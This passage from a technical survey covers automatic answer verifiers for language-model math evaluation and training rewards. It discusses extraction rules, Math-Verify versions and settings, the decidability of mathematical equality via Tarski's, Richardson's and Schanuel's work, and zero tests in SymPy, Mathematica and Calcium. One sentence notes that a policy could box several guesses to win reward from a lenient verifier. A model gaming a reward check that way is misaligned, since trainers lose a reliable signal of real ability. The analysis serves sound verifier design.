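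Parsers can also lose or misread single symbols. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes tests of five rule-based verifiers before training, in which the one from Qwen2.5 dropped the exponent from `\boxed{a^2}`. If this happens to both the response and the reference, $a$ matches $a^2$. Skywork's developers chose Math-Verify but found that parsing could alter the reference answer. Their reward function therefore compares the parsed response with the reference as text, and calls Math-Verify's own comparison only if the texts differ.

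*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives an example in which SymPy fails to match `-4n\mathrm{i}` with `-4in`. The paper attributes the failure to both the order of the letters and the command `\mathrm`, which only sets the *i* upright. The command is the more likely cause, because the order should make no difference once a parser has turned both expressions into ordinary products.

A developer can find reference answers that the parser misreads by printing the parsed references and reading a sample. Comparing each reference with itself will not expose these errors, because the parser turns both copies into the same wrong object.

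### Where to look for the answer

The choice of extraction rule can change a score substantially even when the model's responses stay the same. Gupta and Joshi cite a difference of up to 10 points on MATH from *Tulu 3*. Zhou (2026), in *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, found much larger ones with two models from the Qwen3 family. The prompt told the models to finish with a line of the form "Answer: 12", but their earlier training had taught them to use a box. Zhou sampled eight responses to each problem and marked the same responses with three verifiers:

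- The first looks for "Answer:" in the last 300 characters and compares text after some tidying.
- The second does the same but looks for a box if it finds no such line.
- The third is Math-Verify with its default extraction.

The table shows the accuracy measured with each verifier. MATH-500 is a set of 500 MATH problems. The last two rows are for the same models after training with CRISP, a method that shortens responses.

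| Model and test | "Answer:" only | "Answer:" or box | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500, after CRISP | 84.97% | 85.70% | 93.00% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500, after CRISP | 84.17% | 84.55% | 91.00% |

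Reading the box as well as the "Answer:" line adds about 60 points for the smaller model on MATH-500. Switching to Math-Verify adds another 18, which Zhou attributes to symbolic comparison. But Math-Verify also extracts answers differently, and it adds a few points even on the AIME, where every answer is an integer and symbolic comparison should matter little, so some of the 18 points probably come from extraction. Some may also be false positives. For example, Zhou lists $x^2-2x+1$ as a recovered answer for the reference $(x-1)^2$, but the expanded form would be wrong if the question asked for a factorisation.

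If Math-Verify's verdicts are correct, the first verifier rejects about 81% of the smaller model's correct MATH-500 answers and the second rejects about 19%. In a one-off test, the model has no chance to adapt, so these rejections lower its score. In training, the policy should learn to write the required line, so the false negative rate should fall. Much of the early increase in reward would then come from better formatting rather than better mathematics.

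The CRISP rows show that a change in answer format can distort measured accuracy. After training, the smaller model's accuracy rose by 66 points under the first verifier but fell by 3 under Math-Verify. The trained models often wrote only the "Answer:" line, and Math-Verify could not extract answers such as the name "Evelyn" without a box or dollar signs. Zhou added a second search for that line, which raised the smaller model's accuracy by 3.23 points to about 96.2% and the larger model's by 5.47 points to about 96.5%. The extra search would have added at most 0.73 points before training, so the smaller model barely changed with training and the larger model improved, although Math-Verify alone had shown the larger model getting worse.

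The format instruction may also affect the model's reasoning. In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four Qwen3 models of different sizes with different instructions. With the "Answer:" instruction, 18.1% of the smallest model's responses had a correct answer in a box that the verifier missed, compared with 2.7% for the largest. Even when these answers were counted as correct, all four models scored well below their results with an instruction to use a box. The researchers suspect that the "Answer:" instruction also made the models reason less well. But the two conditions used different equality tests, so the verifier may account for part of the remaining gap.

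### First, last or every match

XTuner, a training toolkit, offers two ways to extract the final answer from a response to a GSM8K problem. The "strict" method requires a fixed marker before the number, and the "flexible" method takes the last number it finds. The flexible method finds more answers, but it would take 24 from "The answer is 12, out of 24 orders". To save time, both methods search only the last 300 characters of the response, so they miss an answer followed by a long explanation.

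For multiple-choice questions, Hugging Face advises against having Math-Verify search for letters and formulas at the same time. When it searches for both, it may mistake a stray letter in the text, such as the word "A", for the answer.

Several boxes in one response can be successive attempts or parts of one answer. Hugging Face's *Releases* records that before version 0.4.1, Math-Verify read `\boxed{1} ahhh no it's \boxed{2}` as an answer with both values. Those earlier versions would presumably have combined the 6 and the 12/24 in the letters example too, and so rejected a correct response. But using only the last box would be wrong when a question has two solutions and the response puts them in separate boxes.

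Verifiers still disagree about answers split across several boxes. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compared several verifiers on the same answers. One correct answer gave the integers from −2 to 2 in one box and those from 10 to 14 in another. The paper reports that Math-Verify rejected this answer, while a script named after Math-Verify in the training library verl accepted it. Accepting a response whenever any one box matches would be a poor solution, because the policy could then box several guesses.

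Extraction is harder when a response covers several problems, as in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026). Its extraction code first looks for a labelled answer under each problem's heading. As a last resort, it assigns boxed results to problems by position, which goes wrong if the model has boxed an intermediate result. The code found a parseable answer in 99.2% of cases, but that figure does not measure how often it found the right one.

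### Settings and versions

The best extraction settings can differ between testing and training. A test of mathematical ability should accept untidy notation, but a training reward can also teach the policy to write properly. Hugging Face therefore recommends switching off the repair of malformed operators and some minor formatting fixes when Math-Verify computes rewards, so that only valid LaTeX is rewarded. It also recommends telling the policy to box its answer and giving boxed answers the highest priority. This makes extraction more predictable, but it rejects some correct answers until the policy has learned the format.

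These settings have a large effect. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) found that two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on half of the pairs of equivalent answers. Versions also differ. According to Hugging Face, version 0.6.0 fixed a bug with equals signs, 0.6.2 began to read decimals written with a comma, and 0.8.0 changed the treatment of boxes that contain units or percentages. PyPI's *recent updates for math-verify* dates version 0.9.0 to January 2026. Advice on settings can also go out of date. One option recommended for rewards, which controls how the program handles equations, has been deprecated since 0.6.0.

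Upgrading the library between training runs can therefore change the reward for the same response. To make results comparable, Zhou recommends reporting the prompt, the extraction rule, the equality test and the library version, and marking a model with the same verifier before and after training. Math-Verify also supports three versions of ANTLR, the software that runs its grammar, and its developers advise users to specify which one to use.

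## Which kinds of answer have a decidable equality test

After the parser turns the response and the reference into mathematical objects, the verifier must determine whether they are equal. For many types of answer, an algorithm can always do this, but for some others no algorithm can. For numbers built from exponentials and logarithms, whether such an algorithm exists depends on an unproved conjecture.

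A yes-or-no question about a class of inputs is decidable if some algorithm halts on every input in the class with the right answer. The definition sets no time limit, so a decidable question can still take too long to answer in practice. A verifier can usually test whether two answers are equal by subtracting one from the other and testing whether the result is zero. As Yap explains in *Is It Really Zero?* (2006), this works for any class of expressions that allows subtraction.

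### Fractions, polynomials and roots

The simplest method is to rewrite both answers in a canonical form, a unique standard way of writing each object, and compare the text. A fraction of whole numbers is in canonical form when it is in lowest terms and has a positive denominator. Both 12/24 and −3/−6 become 1/2, and so does the decimal 0.5 once the verifier reads it as 5/10. Cross-multiplying also works, since $a/b=c/d$ exactly when $ad=bc$. Yap mentions the fraction 150111101515/450300034545, which looks like 1/3 but isn't, because three times its numerator is 450333304545.

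To put a polynomial in canonical form, a program multiplies out the brackets, combines like terms and lists them in a fixed order. Both $(x+1)^2$ and $x(x+2)+1$ become $x^2+2x+1$. Comparing canonical forms is a reliable test of equality because two polynomials that agree for all real numbers have the same coefficients.

For a quotient of two polynomials, the verifier must also cancel common factors and scale the numerator and denominator so that the denominator's leading coefficient is 1. This turns $(x^2-1)/(x-1)$ into $x+1$. The two expressions are equal except at $x=1$, where the quotient is undefined, so questions about a function's domain need a separate rule.

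The same method covers answers that contain π and no other special constants. π is transcendental, meaning it is not a root of any non-zero polynomial with whole-number coefficients. It therefore behaves like a variable, and $(\pi^2-1)/(\pi-1)$ equals $\pi+1$ for the same reason as the version with $x$. *Finite models for positive combinatorial and exponential algebra* (2024) uses this fact to decide equality for a class of constants that reduce to such quotients.

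Numbers such as √2 are algebraic, meaning they are roots of polynomials with integer coefficients. A polynomial alone may not identify the number, since √2 and −√2 are both roots of $x^2-2$. Yap describes a common solution, storing the polynomial with an interval that contains only one of its roots, such as the interval from 1 to 2 for √2. Programs can add, subtract, multiply and divide numbers in this form. To compare two numbers, a program can find the minimal polynomial of each, which is the lowest-degree polynomial with rational coefficients and leading coefficient 1 that has the number as a root. Equal numbers have the same minimal polynomial. If the polynomials match, the program narrows the intervals until it can tell whether they contain the same root.

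Suppose the reference is $\sqrt2+\sqrt3$ and the response is $\sqrt{5+2\sqrt6}$. If $x$ is the reference, squaring gives $x^2=5+2\sqrt6$. Moving the 5 to the left and squaring again gives $(x^2-5)^2=24$, or

$$x^4-10x^2+1=0$$

The response satisfies the same equation, because its square is also $5+2\sqrt6$. The equation has four roots, approximately ±0.318 and ±3.146. Both answers are between 3 and 4, and the equation has only one root in that range, so they are equal. This algebra becomes too slow for large expressions, and Yap recommends a numerical method that relies on a known minimum size for non-zero algebraic numbers.

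### Sets defined by inequalities

An answer can also be a set of real numbers or a region of the plane. If the reference is the interval $(1, 2)$ and the response is $x^2-3x+2<0$, the two describe the same set if every real number $x$ satisfies the inequality exactly when $1<x<2$.

Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers that combines addition, multiplication and comparison with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is" (1951 result, summarised in Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026, *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*). The algorithm works by quantifier elimination, which replaces a claim that a number exists with a condition that no longer mentions the number. For example, "there is a real $x$ with $x^2+bx+c=0$" becomes $b^2-4c\ge0$. After the algorithm has removed every variable, only comparisons between known numbers are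 left.

Tarski's algorithm can also handle absolute values, because $|u|$ is the number $v$ with $v\ge0$ and $v^2=u^2$. It can therefore decide whether $|f|$ and $f$ are the same function when $f$ is a polynomial. However, its running time can grow extremely fast with the number of variables.

### Formulas, patterns, groups and programs

Some questions in mathematics and computer science have answers that are neither numbers nor functions of real numbers, and for several of these types equality is undecidable because of the halting problem. This problem asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input, and Turing proved that no algorithm can answer it for every program and input. *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) gives a short version of the proof. If such an algorithm existed, someone could number all programs and use the algorithm to write a program H that halts on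 input $x$ exactly when program number $x$ does not halt on input $x$. Given its own number as input, H would then halt exactly when it does not, which is a contradiction.

An equality test for programs would solve the halting problem. For any program P, we can write a program Q that takes a number $n$, runs P for $n$ steps, and prints 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. Q always finishes, and it prints 0 for every $n$ exactly when P never halts, so testing whether Q is equal to a program that always prints 0 would determine whether P halts.

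The table covers this and other types of answer. Several of the results are in Poonen's survey, and the row on whole-number formulas is from *Undecidability, Chaos and Universality in Arithmetic Terms* (2026).

| Type of answer | Two answers are equal if they | Decidable? | Method or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean formula, such as "*p* or not *q*" | have the same truth table | Yes | Compare all rows of the truth table |
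| Regular expression, a pattern for matching text | match the same strings | Yes | Convert both to the smallest equivalent finite automaton |
| Linear recurrence with starting values, such as the Fibonacci rule | produce the same sequence | Yes | Compare as many terms as the orders of the two recurrences add up to |
| Product of generators in a free group | reduce to the same product | Yes | Cancel neighbouring inverses |
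| Knot | can deform into each other | Yes | An algorithm by Haken, completed by Hemion |
| Context-free grammar, a set of rules for building strings | generate the same strings | No | No algorithm can tell whether a grammar generates every string |
| Group presentation, a list of generators and relations | describe groups with the same structure | No | No algorithm can always recognise the group with one element |
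| Formula of first-order logic | are true in the same structures | No | Church and Turing proved it |
| Whole-number formula with powers and rounded-down division | agree for all whole numbers | No | Such formulas can encode integer equations |
| Computer program | give the same output for every input | No | It would solve the halting problem |

The equality test can be slow even for kinds of answer marked "yes" in the table. For example, the truth table of a formula with 30 variables has over a billion rows. Many cases are also easy within the kinds marked "no", since a verifier can often quickly show that two short programs differ by running them on a few inputs.

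### Richardson's theorem

Most formulas in mathematics questions contain functions such as sine, which Tarski's algorithm cannot handle. Because $\sin \pi x$ is zero exactly when $x$ is an integer, a formula about real numbers can use sine to pick out the integers, and equations in integers are much harder than equations in real numbers. Hilbert's tenth problem, from 1900, asked for an algorithm to decide whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such algorithm exists, by showing that these equations can encode the behaviour of any program.

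In 1968, Daniel Richardson used an earlier result about integer equations to prove that equality of functions is undecidable for a class of ordinary formulas. The proof is easier with Matiyasevich's theorem. This outline follows Poonen's version, with slightly different constants.

Let $p(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ be a polynomial with integer coefficients. Now let the variables take any real values, and define

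$$f(x)=p(x)^2+G(x)\left(\sin^2\pi x_1+\dots+\sin^2\pi x_n\right)$$

where $G$ is a positive polynomial. If $p$ is zero at some point with integer coordinates, $f$ is zero there too, because all the sines vanish. If $p$ has no integer zero, a suitable $G$ keeps $f$ at or above the threshold $c=\tfrac12$ everywhere. At an integer point, $p$ is then a non-zero integer, so $f$ is at least 1. Close to an integer point, $p^2$ has had no room to fall very far, and farther away the sine term is large.

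To turn this into a proof, choose a positive polynomial $K(x)$ that is at least as large as the slope of $p$ at every point within half a unit of $x$ in each coordinate, and let $G=2K^2+1$. Suppose that $f(x)<\tfrac12$ at some point $x$, and let $m$ be the nearest integer point, at distance $d$. Since $\sin^2\pi t\ge4t^2$ when $t$ is between −½ and ½, the sine term is at least $4Gd^2$. It is also less than ½, so $d$ is less than $1/(4K)$, and $p$ changes by less than ¼ between $x$ and $m$. Since $p(x)^2<\tfrac12$, $|p(x)|$ is less than 0.71, so $|p(m)|$ is less than $0.71+0.25=0.96$. But $p(m)$ is an integer, so it must be 0, and $m$ solves the equation.

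The function $f$ thus falls below ½ somewhere exactly when $p=0$ has an integer solution. For example, $x^2-2=0$ has the real solution √2 but no integer solution. With $K=x^2+2$, the factor $G$ is 33 at √2, and $f$ is about 31 there even though $p$ is zero.

The last step turns a question about size into a question about equality. For any real number $u$, the expression $|u|-u$ is 0 if $u\ge0$ and positive if $u<0$. Therefore

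$$h(x)=|f(x)-c|-(f(x)-c)$$

is identically zero, meaning zero for all values of the variables, exactly when $f$ never falls below $c$, and so exactly when $p=0$ has no integer solution. An algorithm that could always tell whether such an $h$ equals 0 would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, so there is none.

The reference answer in this proof is always 0. A developer therefore cannot avoid undecidability by keeping reference answers simple, because the response alone can cause it. Poonen points out that automatic homework graders sometimes have to decide whether two expressions define the same function, and no algorithm can always decide this for $|f|$ and $f$ if $f$ may contain sines.

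Limiting expressions to one variable does not make equality decidable either. Poonen describes a curve with coordinates $x\sin x$, $x\sin x^3$, $x\sin x^5$ and so on, which comes arbitrarily close to every point of $n$-dimensional space. If $f$ falls below ½ at a point, it stays below ½ in a small region around that point, and the curve passes through the region. Substituting the curve's coordinates for $x_1,\dots,x_n$ therefore gives a function of $x$ alone that falls below ½ somewhere exactly when $f$ does.

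### Which functions the theorem needs

Richardson's original class contained every function that can be built from the constants 1, π and log 2 and the functions $x$, $\sin x$ and $e^x$ by addition, subtraction, multiplication and composition. He needed log 2 and $e^x$ because in 1968 the known result about integer equations still involved powers such as $2^x$. After Matiyasevich's proof, B. F. Caviness observed that log 2 and $e^x$ were unnecessary, and in 1974 Paul Wang showed that even for the smaller class, no algorithm can decide whether a function has a zero.

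Laczkovich (2003), in *The removal of π from some undecidable problems involving elementary functions*, then showed that π and most of the compositions are unnecessary for undecidability. For functions built from integers, $x$, $\sin x^n$ and $\sin(x\sin x^n)$, with $n=1,2,\dots$, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication, it is undecidable whether a given function has a positive value anywhere, or whether it has a zero.

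The results for these smaller classes, which contain no absolute value, are about signs and zeros. The proof uses the absolute value in $h$ to extend them to equality. According to *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975* (2025), a history of the field, this use of the absolute value made Richardson's result somewhat controversial at the time. The criticism had some merit, because equality is decidable for some classes that contain sines but no absolute value.

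Equality is decidable, for example, for polynomials in $x$, $\sin x^n$ and $\cos x^n$ with rational coefficients. This follows from a lemma in *Schanuel's conjecture and the roots of elementary functions* (Laczkovich, 2025). A program can put these expressions in a canonical form by replacing $\cos^2$ with $1-\sin^2$ until no cosine has a power above 1, then collecting terms. Both $\cos^4x-\sin^4x$ and $\cos^2x-\sin^2x$ become $1-2\sin^2x$, so they are equal. Many textbook identities are of this type, because the angle formulas turn terms such as $\sin 2x$ and $\cos 3x$ into polynomials in $\sin x$ and $\cos x$.

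It is hard to exclude the absolute value from a general verifier, though, because any verifier that accepts square roots of arbitrary expressions also accepts $\sqrt{u^2}$, which equals $|u|$ for every real number $u$. Responses can also contain unevaluated integrals. Poonen reports another result of Wang's, that no algorithm can always tell whether an integral over the whole real line converges, so no verifier can always determine whether such a response has a value.

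### Confirming a difference and confirming an equality

Computing more digits can prove that a number is not zero, but never that it is zero. Yap calls this the central difficulty. Even after 30 zeros, the next digit may still be nonzero. Yap cites Ron Graham's example of two unequal sums of nine square roots, all of whole numbers slightly above a million, that differ by less than $10^{-36}$. For algebraic numbers like these, the algebraic methods described earlier can decide whether the difference is zero. A general class of functions may have no such method.

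Functions have the same asymmetry. The functions in Richardson's proof are continuous, so if two of them differ, they differ at some point with rational coordinates, and computing both values there to enough digits reveals the difference. A program that works through all such points with increasing precision will eventually find a difference if there is one, but it will never stop if the functions are equal.

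A verifier has to stop at some point, and its designer must choose whether it then accepts or rejects an answer that it has neither proved equal to the reference nor proved different. Undecidability can cause only false negatives if the verifier rejects these answers, and only false positives if it accepts them.

The asymmetry also limits any proof system that is sound, meaning that everything provable in it is true, and whose proofs a program can list one by one. Such a system cannot prove every true identity $h=0$ in Richardson's class. If it could, a program could run two searches side by side, one through the list of proofs and the other through points and digits. The first would succeed if $h$ is identically zero, and the second would succeed if not. The program would therefore decide equality for the whole class, which contradicts Richardson's theorem.

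Poonen gives this argument in a general form and adds that there must be infinitely many unprovable cases, because a program could store a finite number of exceptions in a list. New axioms cannot make every case provable, since the argument applies again to the extended system. The argument covers any computer algebra system or proof assistant that never declares unequal functions equal. It also covers ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. If ZFC is consistent and everything it proves about integers is true, someone could in principle write down a particular polynomial that has no integer zero although ZFC cannot prove this. The corresponding function $h$ would then be identically zero, but ZFC could not prove it.

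### Numbers built from exponentials and logarithms

Richardson's theorem is about functions, but many final answers are single numbers, such as $e^2+\log 3$. Without a variable there is no way to search through all integers, so the proof does not carry over. No one has found an algorithm that provably always recognises zero for constants built from exponentials and logarithms, nor has anyone proved that none exists. Poonen's example is the equation

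$$e^{e^r}+e^s+t=0$$

for rational numbers $r$, $s$ and $t$. It looks as though this should almost never hold, but there is no known method that is certain to decide it for every choice of the three numbers.

Mathematicians expect that numbers like these are equal only when the ordinary rules of algebra, exponentials and logarithms make them equal. Schanuel's conjecture, from the 1960s, makes this expectation precise. It uses two kinds of independence. Numbers are linearly independent over the rationals if no combination of them with rational coefficients is zero, except the one whose coefficients are all zero. They are algebraically independent if no non-zero polynomial with rational coefficients is zero when one substitutes the numbers for its variables. The conjecture states that if $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_k$ are complex numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals, then at least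 $k$ of the $2k$ numbers

$$\beta_1,\dots,\beta_k,\;e^{\beta_1},\dots,e^{\beta_k}$$

are algebraically independent.

*Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*, by Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues, gives the example of log 2, log 3 and log 5. These are linearly independent, because a relation between them would give two different prime factorisations of the same whole number. The conjecture then implies that at least three of the six numbers log 2, log 3, log 5, 2, 3 and 5 are algebraically independent. Whole numbers cannot belong to an algebraically independent set, so those three must be the logarithms. If the conjecture is true, therefore, no unexpected algebraic relation holds between them. For example, log 5 cannot equal a polynomial in log 2 and log 3 with rational coefficients.

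Applying the conjecture to 1 and $i\pi$ would similarly show that e and π are algebraically independent, which Karimov and colleagues list as unproved. They report that experts in the 1970s thought the conjecture very likely true and extremely hard to prove, and that little has changed. D'Aquino and Eterović still had to assume it in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (November 2026).

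### Richardson's zero test

Richardson also developed a zero test for such constants, and Karimov and colleagues describe how it works. The test accepts expressions made from rational numbers with the four arithmetic operations, roots, exponentials and logarithms. Because it works with complex numbers, it also covers π, which is $\log(-1)/i$, and the trigonometric functions.

If the reference is log 2 + log 3 and the response is log 6, the test must determine whether log 6 − log 2 − log 3 is zero. It runs two searches in parallel. One computes the value to more and more digits and stops if they show that it is not zero. The other looks for whole-number relations between the logarithms in the expression, and between any exponents.

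Here the second search soon finds the candidate relation log 6 − log 2 − log 3 = 0. Numerical agreement alone cannot prove it, so the test checks the matching product, 6 × 2⁻¹ × 3⁻¹, which is exactly 1. Only whole-number multiples of $2\pi i$ have an exponential of 1, so the left side of the relation must be one of them. A rough calculation shows that its absolute value is less than 1, so the multiple must be zero and the relation is exact. The test can then replace log 6 with log 2 + log 3 in the original expression, and everything cancels.

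In a longer expression, the test would repeat these steps. Each replacement removes an exponential or a logarithm, so the number of replacements is finite. When no relation is left, Schanuel's conjecture implies that the remaining exponentials and logarithms are algebraically independent. The expression can then be zero only if it cancels by ordinary algebra, which a program can check. If it does not cancel, the search through the digits will show that its value is not zero. The conjecture also guarantees that every true relation has a proof of the kind in the example, so the second search cannot miss one.

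Any verdict the test returns is correct whether or not the conjecture is true, but the guarantee that it returns one depends on the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, two numbers could be equal in a way the test cannot detect, and the test would then run forever. Another of Richardson's procedures covers a wider class, the elementary numbers, which includes solutions of equations such as $x+e^x=0$. It stores each number as a system of equations and a sufficiently precise approximation, much as one stores an algebraic number as a polynomial and an interval. *What is a closed-form number?* says the procedure more or less solves the problem "in practice". According to the same paper, Richardson has also shown that if the conjecture is false, it has a counterexample among the elementary numbers.

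"In practice" overstates how usable the procedure is. *Calcium* (2020), which describes software for exact arithmetic, notes that no one seems to have implemented the procedure in full and that nested exponentials can require enormous precision. For example, $\exp(-e^{-e^{10}})$ is not 1, but it is indistinguishable from 1 in the first 9,500 decimal places.

Tarski asked whether his algorithm could be extended to statements that include $e^x$. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that it can if Schanuel's conjecture is true for real numbers, and Berarducci and Gallinaro have since found a new proof. Under that assumption, equality is decidable for functions built from polynomials, real exponentials and absolute values, so including absolute values does not by itself make equality undecidable. Unlike the sine function, $e^x$ does not repeat over the real numbers, so a formula cannot use repetition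 to pick out the integers. Over the complex numbers it does repeat, since $e^z=1$ for every whole-number multiple of $2\pi i$, and Poonen notes that some questions are then undecidable.

Macintyre and Wilkie also showed that a weaker conjecture would be enough. As Karimov and colleagues explain, it states that a program can calculate, from a number's defining equations, how close to zero the number can be without being zero. With such a bound, a program could always decide whether the number is zero by computing it to a number of digits known in advance.

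### What undecidability does not show

An undecidability theorem is about an infinite class of questions. Poonen points out that a single yes-or-no question cannot be undecidable in this sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly. The same applies to any finite list of questions. If a training run limits the length of responses, there are only finitely many possible pairs of response and reference, so a table of correct verdicts exists in principle, though no one could compile it. Richardson's theorem therefore does not imply that there will be any wrong verdicts on a particular dataset.

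The theorem also does not show how common hard cases are. The functions in its proof are hard to compare because each one encodes an integer equation, and some of those equations encode the behaviour of a program. A question written for students or competitors has an answer its author could work out, and a policy that reaches the same answer in another form has usually used ordinary algebraic steps, which a verifier may well be able to retrace. This is a reason to expect few hard cases in practice, but only a count of the answers a verifier leaves undecided could confirm it.

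The answer type is therefore more informative than the theorem. Exact equality tests exist for *DAPO*'s integers and for every kind of answer that the Open LLM Leaderboard's old program got wrong, so undecidability did not cause that program's failures.

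## Symbolic comparison in computer algebra systems

Software can fail to recognise that two answers are equal even when an algorithm exists to prove it. General computer algebra systems accept almost any expression and must respond quickly, so they rely heavily on rewriting rules and numerical checks that usually work. A verifier that calls such a system has the same limitations.

Suppose the reference answer is $\log(5+2\sqrt6)$ and a response ends in $2\log(\sqrt2+\sqrt3)$. Since $\sqrt2+\sqrt3$ is positive, twice its logarithm is the logarithm of its square, $5+2\sqrt6$, so the two answers are equal. Both are about 2.29243.

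### SymPy's tests

SymPy's `==` tests only structure, so it returns False here, where one answer is a product of 2 and a logarithm and the other is a single logarithm.

To compare values, many verifiers check whether `simplify(a - b)` returns 0. The `simplify` function tries many rewriting methods and returns the result that is simplest by some measure. If it returns 0, then barring bugs, a chain of algebraic steps connects the two answers. Any other result is inconclusive, because the function may have missed the right step. pita's *Math Grader* nevertheless returns True if the simplified difference is zero and False otherwise.

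SymPy's *Best Practices* advises programmers to avoid `simplify` in their code because it can be slow and doesn't guarantee the form of its output. It recommends specialised functions such as `cancel`, which removes common factors from a quotient of polynomials and reliably determines whether the quotient is zero. But `cancel` has no rule for combining logarithms, so it cannot reduce $\log(\sqrt2+\sqrt3)/\log(5+2\sqrt6)$ to ½, which requires recognising that $5+2\sqrt6=(\sqrt2+\sqrt3)^2$. *Calcium* reported in 2020 that SymPy failed to simplify this expression, though later versions may do better.

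SymPy also has a method for testing equality, `equals`, which returns True, False or None. According to SymPy's source code, its main steps for two constants are:

1. If the trees are the same, return True.
2. Simplify the difference, and return True if it becomes 0.
3. Compute the difference numerically, raising the precision up to a fixed maximum. If a reliable non-zero value appears, return False.
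4. Choose a root of a whole number in the difference, such as √6. Treat it as an unknown and solve for the values that would make the difference zero. If the root is one of them, return True.
5. Try to find the minimal polynomial of the difference. Return True if it is $x$, the minimal polynomial of zero, and False if it is anything else.
6. Return None.

Step 4 could prove the equality in the example even if `simplify` fails. Replacing √6 by an unknown $s$ gives $2\log(\sqrt2+\sqrt3)=\log(5+2s)$, so $s=\tfrac12\left((\sqrt2+\sqrt3)^2-5\right)$, which expands to √6. SymPy would have to solve for $s$ and expand the square. Step 5 would not help, because it works only for expressions that SymPy recognises as algebraic numbers.

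For expressions with variables, SymPy's `equals` substitutes 0, 1 and random values and checks whether the difference between the two expressions changes. In the source code, every route to True also includes a symbolic step. The tutorial mentions only the numerical part, which suggests that True could result from two functions happening to agree at the chosen points. In *Mathematical equality of objects or expression in SymPy* (Dhingra, 2016), a discussion among SymPy's developers, Meurer thought that a True could be wrong for this reason. Chris Smith replied that `equals` should never return True for a doubtful expression, and Meurer conceded that he might have misremembered.

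For constants, a None usually suggests that the answers are equal. Two short answers that differ nearly always differ in their first few digits, so step 3 catches most unequal pairs. In *what does Equal and == do in sympy* (2012), a contributor describes None as the worst case for an expression that is zero but will not simplify to zero. If a verifier treats None as False, most of the answers it rejects at this point are therefore correct.

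### Mathematica's tests

Mathematica's `==` (`Equal`) tests value rather than form. According to Wolfram Research's *Equal*, the operator compares exact numbers by using numerical approximation to show that they differ and symbolic methods to show that they are equal. If neither succeeds, it returns the equation unchanged, so a program that expects True or False has to handle this third outcome.

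The documentation gives an example of an equality that `Equal` cannot decide:

$$\mathrm{erf}\left(\log4+2\log\sin\tfrac{\pi}{8}\right)=\mathrm{erf}\left(\log(2-\sqrt2)\right)$$

Here erf is the error function from statistics. The difficulty is in the logarithms. Those on the left-hand side combine to $\log\left(4\sin^2\tfrac{\pi}{8}\right)$, and $4\sin^2\tfrac{\pi}{8}=2-2\cos\tfrac{\pi}{4}=2-\sqrt2$. The argument is similar to the one in the running example, with a trigonometric identity in place of the square. Mathematica's slower `FullSimplify` proves the equality.

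`Equal` can also fail to decide whether two numbers are equal if they differ by very little, because Mathematica limits the extra precision it uses. The user can raise this limit or, for algebraic numbers, call `RootReduce`, which uses exact methods.

`PossibleZeroQ` always returns True or False, but it is sometimes wrong. It returns True if quick symbolic and numerical methods suggest that an expression is zero. Wolfram Research's *PossibleZeroQ*, as it stood in November 2026, calls the test "quick but not always accurate" and warns that it may return True for non-zero numbers close to zero, such as $10^{-20000}$ added to an expression that equals zero. An optional setting gives provably correct results for explicit algebraic numbers but does not cover logarithms.

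A verifier that uses `Equal` can produce false negatives if it rejects an answer whenever `Equal` returns the equation unchanged. Using `PossibleZeroQ` can instead produce false positives. These should be very rare among honest attempts, because a wrong answer to an ordinary question is seldom within $10^{-100}$ of the right one.

### Wrong matrix ranks

These weaknesses can also cause errors inside other calculations, where the user never sees the zero test. The mathematician Fredrik Johansson demonstrated this in April 2021, in a talk on *Calcium*, his software library for exact arithmetic with real and complex numbers. He took the difference from the running example,

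$$X=2\log(\sqrt2+\sqrt3)-\log(5+2\sqrt6)$$

which is zero, and asked several systems for the ranks of two matrices:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&X\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&X+e^{-1000}\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows. Every entry of $A$ is zero, so its rank is 0. The top right entry of $B$ is $e^{-1000}$, which has 434 zeros after the decimal point but is not zero, so the rank of $B$ is 1.

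Maple 2020 and SageMath 9.2 gave $A$ a rank of 1, so they failed to recognize the zero. Mathematica 12.2 gave $B$ a rank of 0, so it treated a tiny non-zero number as zero. Calcium 0.3 computed both ranks correctly.

These results are more than five years old and do not show how current versions behave, but some of the documentation still describes similar weaknesses. Wolfram Research's *ZeroTest* (1988), a page about an option for linear algebra functions, gives an example in which Mathematica's equation solver gives a wrong answer for a matrix with its automatic zero test and the right answer with a stronger test. A verifier can have the same problem if it computes a determinant or a rank to check a property of an answer.

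### How Calcium reaches a verdict

Calcium keeps a list of proved relations, which are polynomial equations with rational coefficients between the numbers in a calculation. In the running example it can write $a$ for $\log(\sqrt2+\sqrt3)$ and $b$ for $\log(5+2\sqrt6)$, so the question is whether $2a-b$ is zero. *Calcium* describes the procedure as a loop:

1. Reduce the expression using the known relations. If it becomes 0, return True.
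2. If the list provably contains every relation between these numbers, return False.
3. Compute an interval that is certain to contain the value. If the interval excludes 0, return False.
4. Search for new relations, prove them, and add them to the list.
5. Increase the precision and repeat. At the work limit, return Unknown.

The paper suggests starting with 64 binary digits of precision (about 19 decimal digits) and repeatedly doubling up to 4,096 (more than 1,200 decimal digits).

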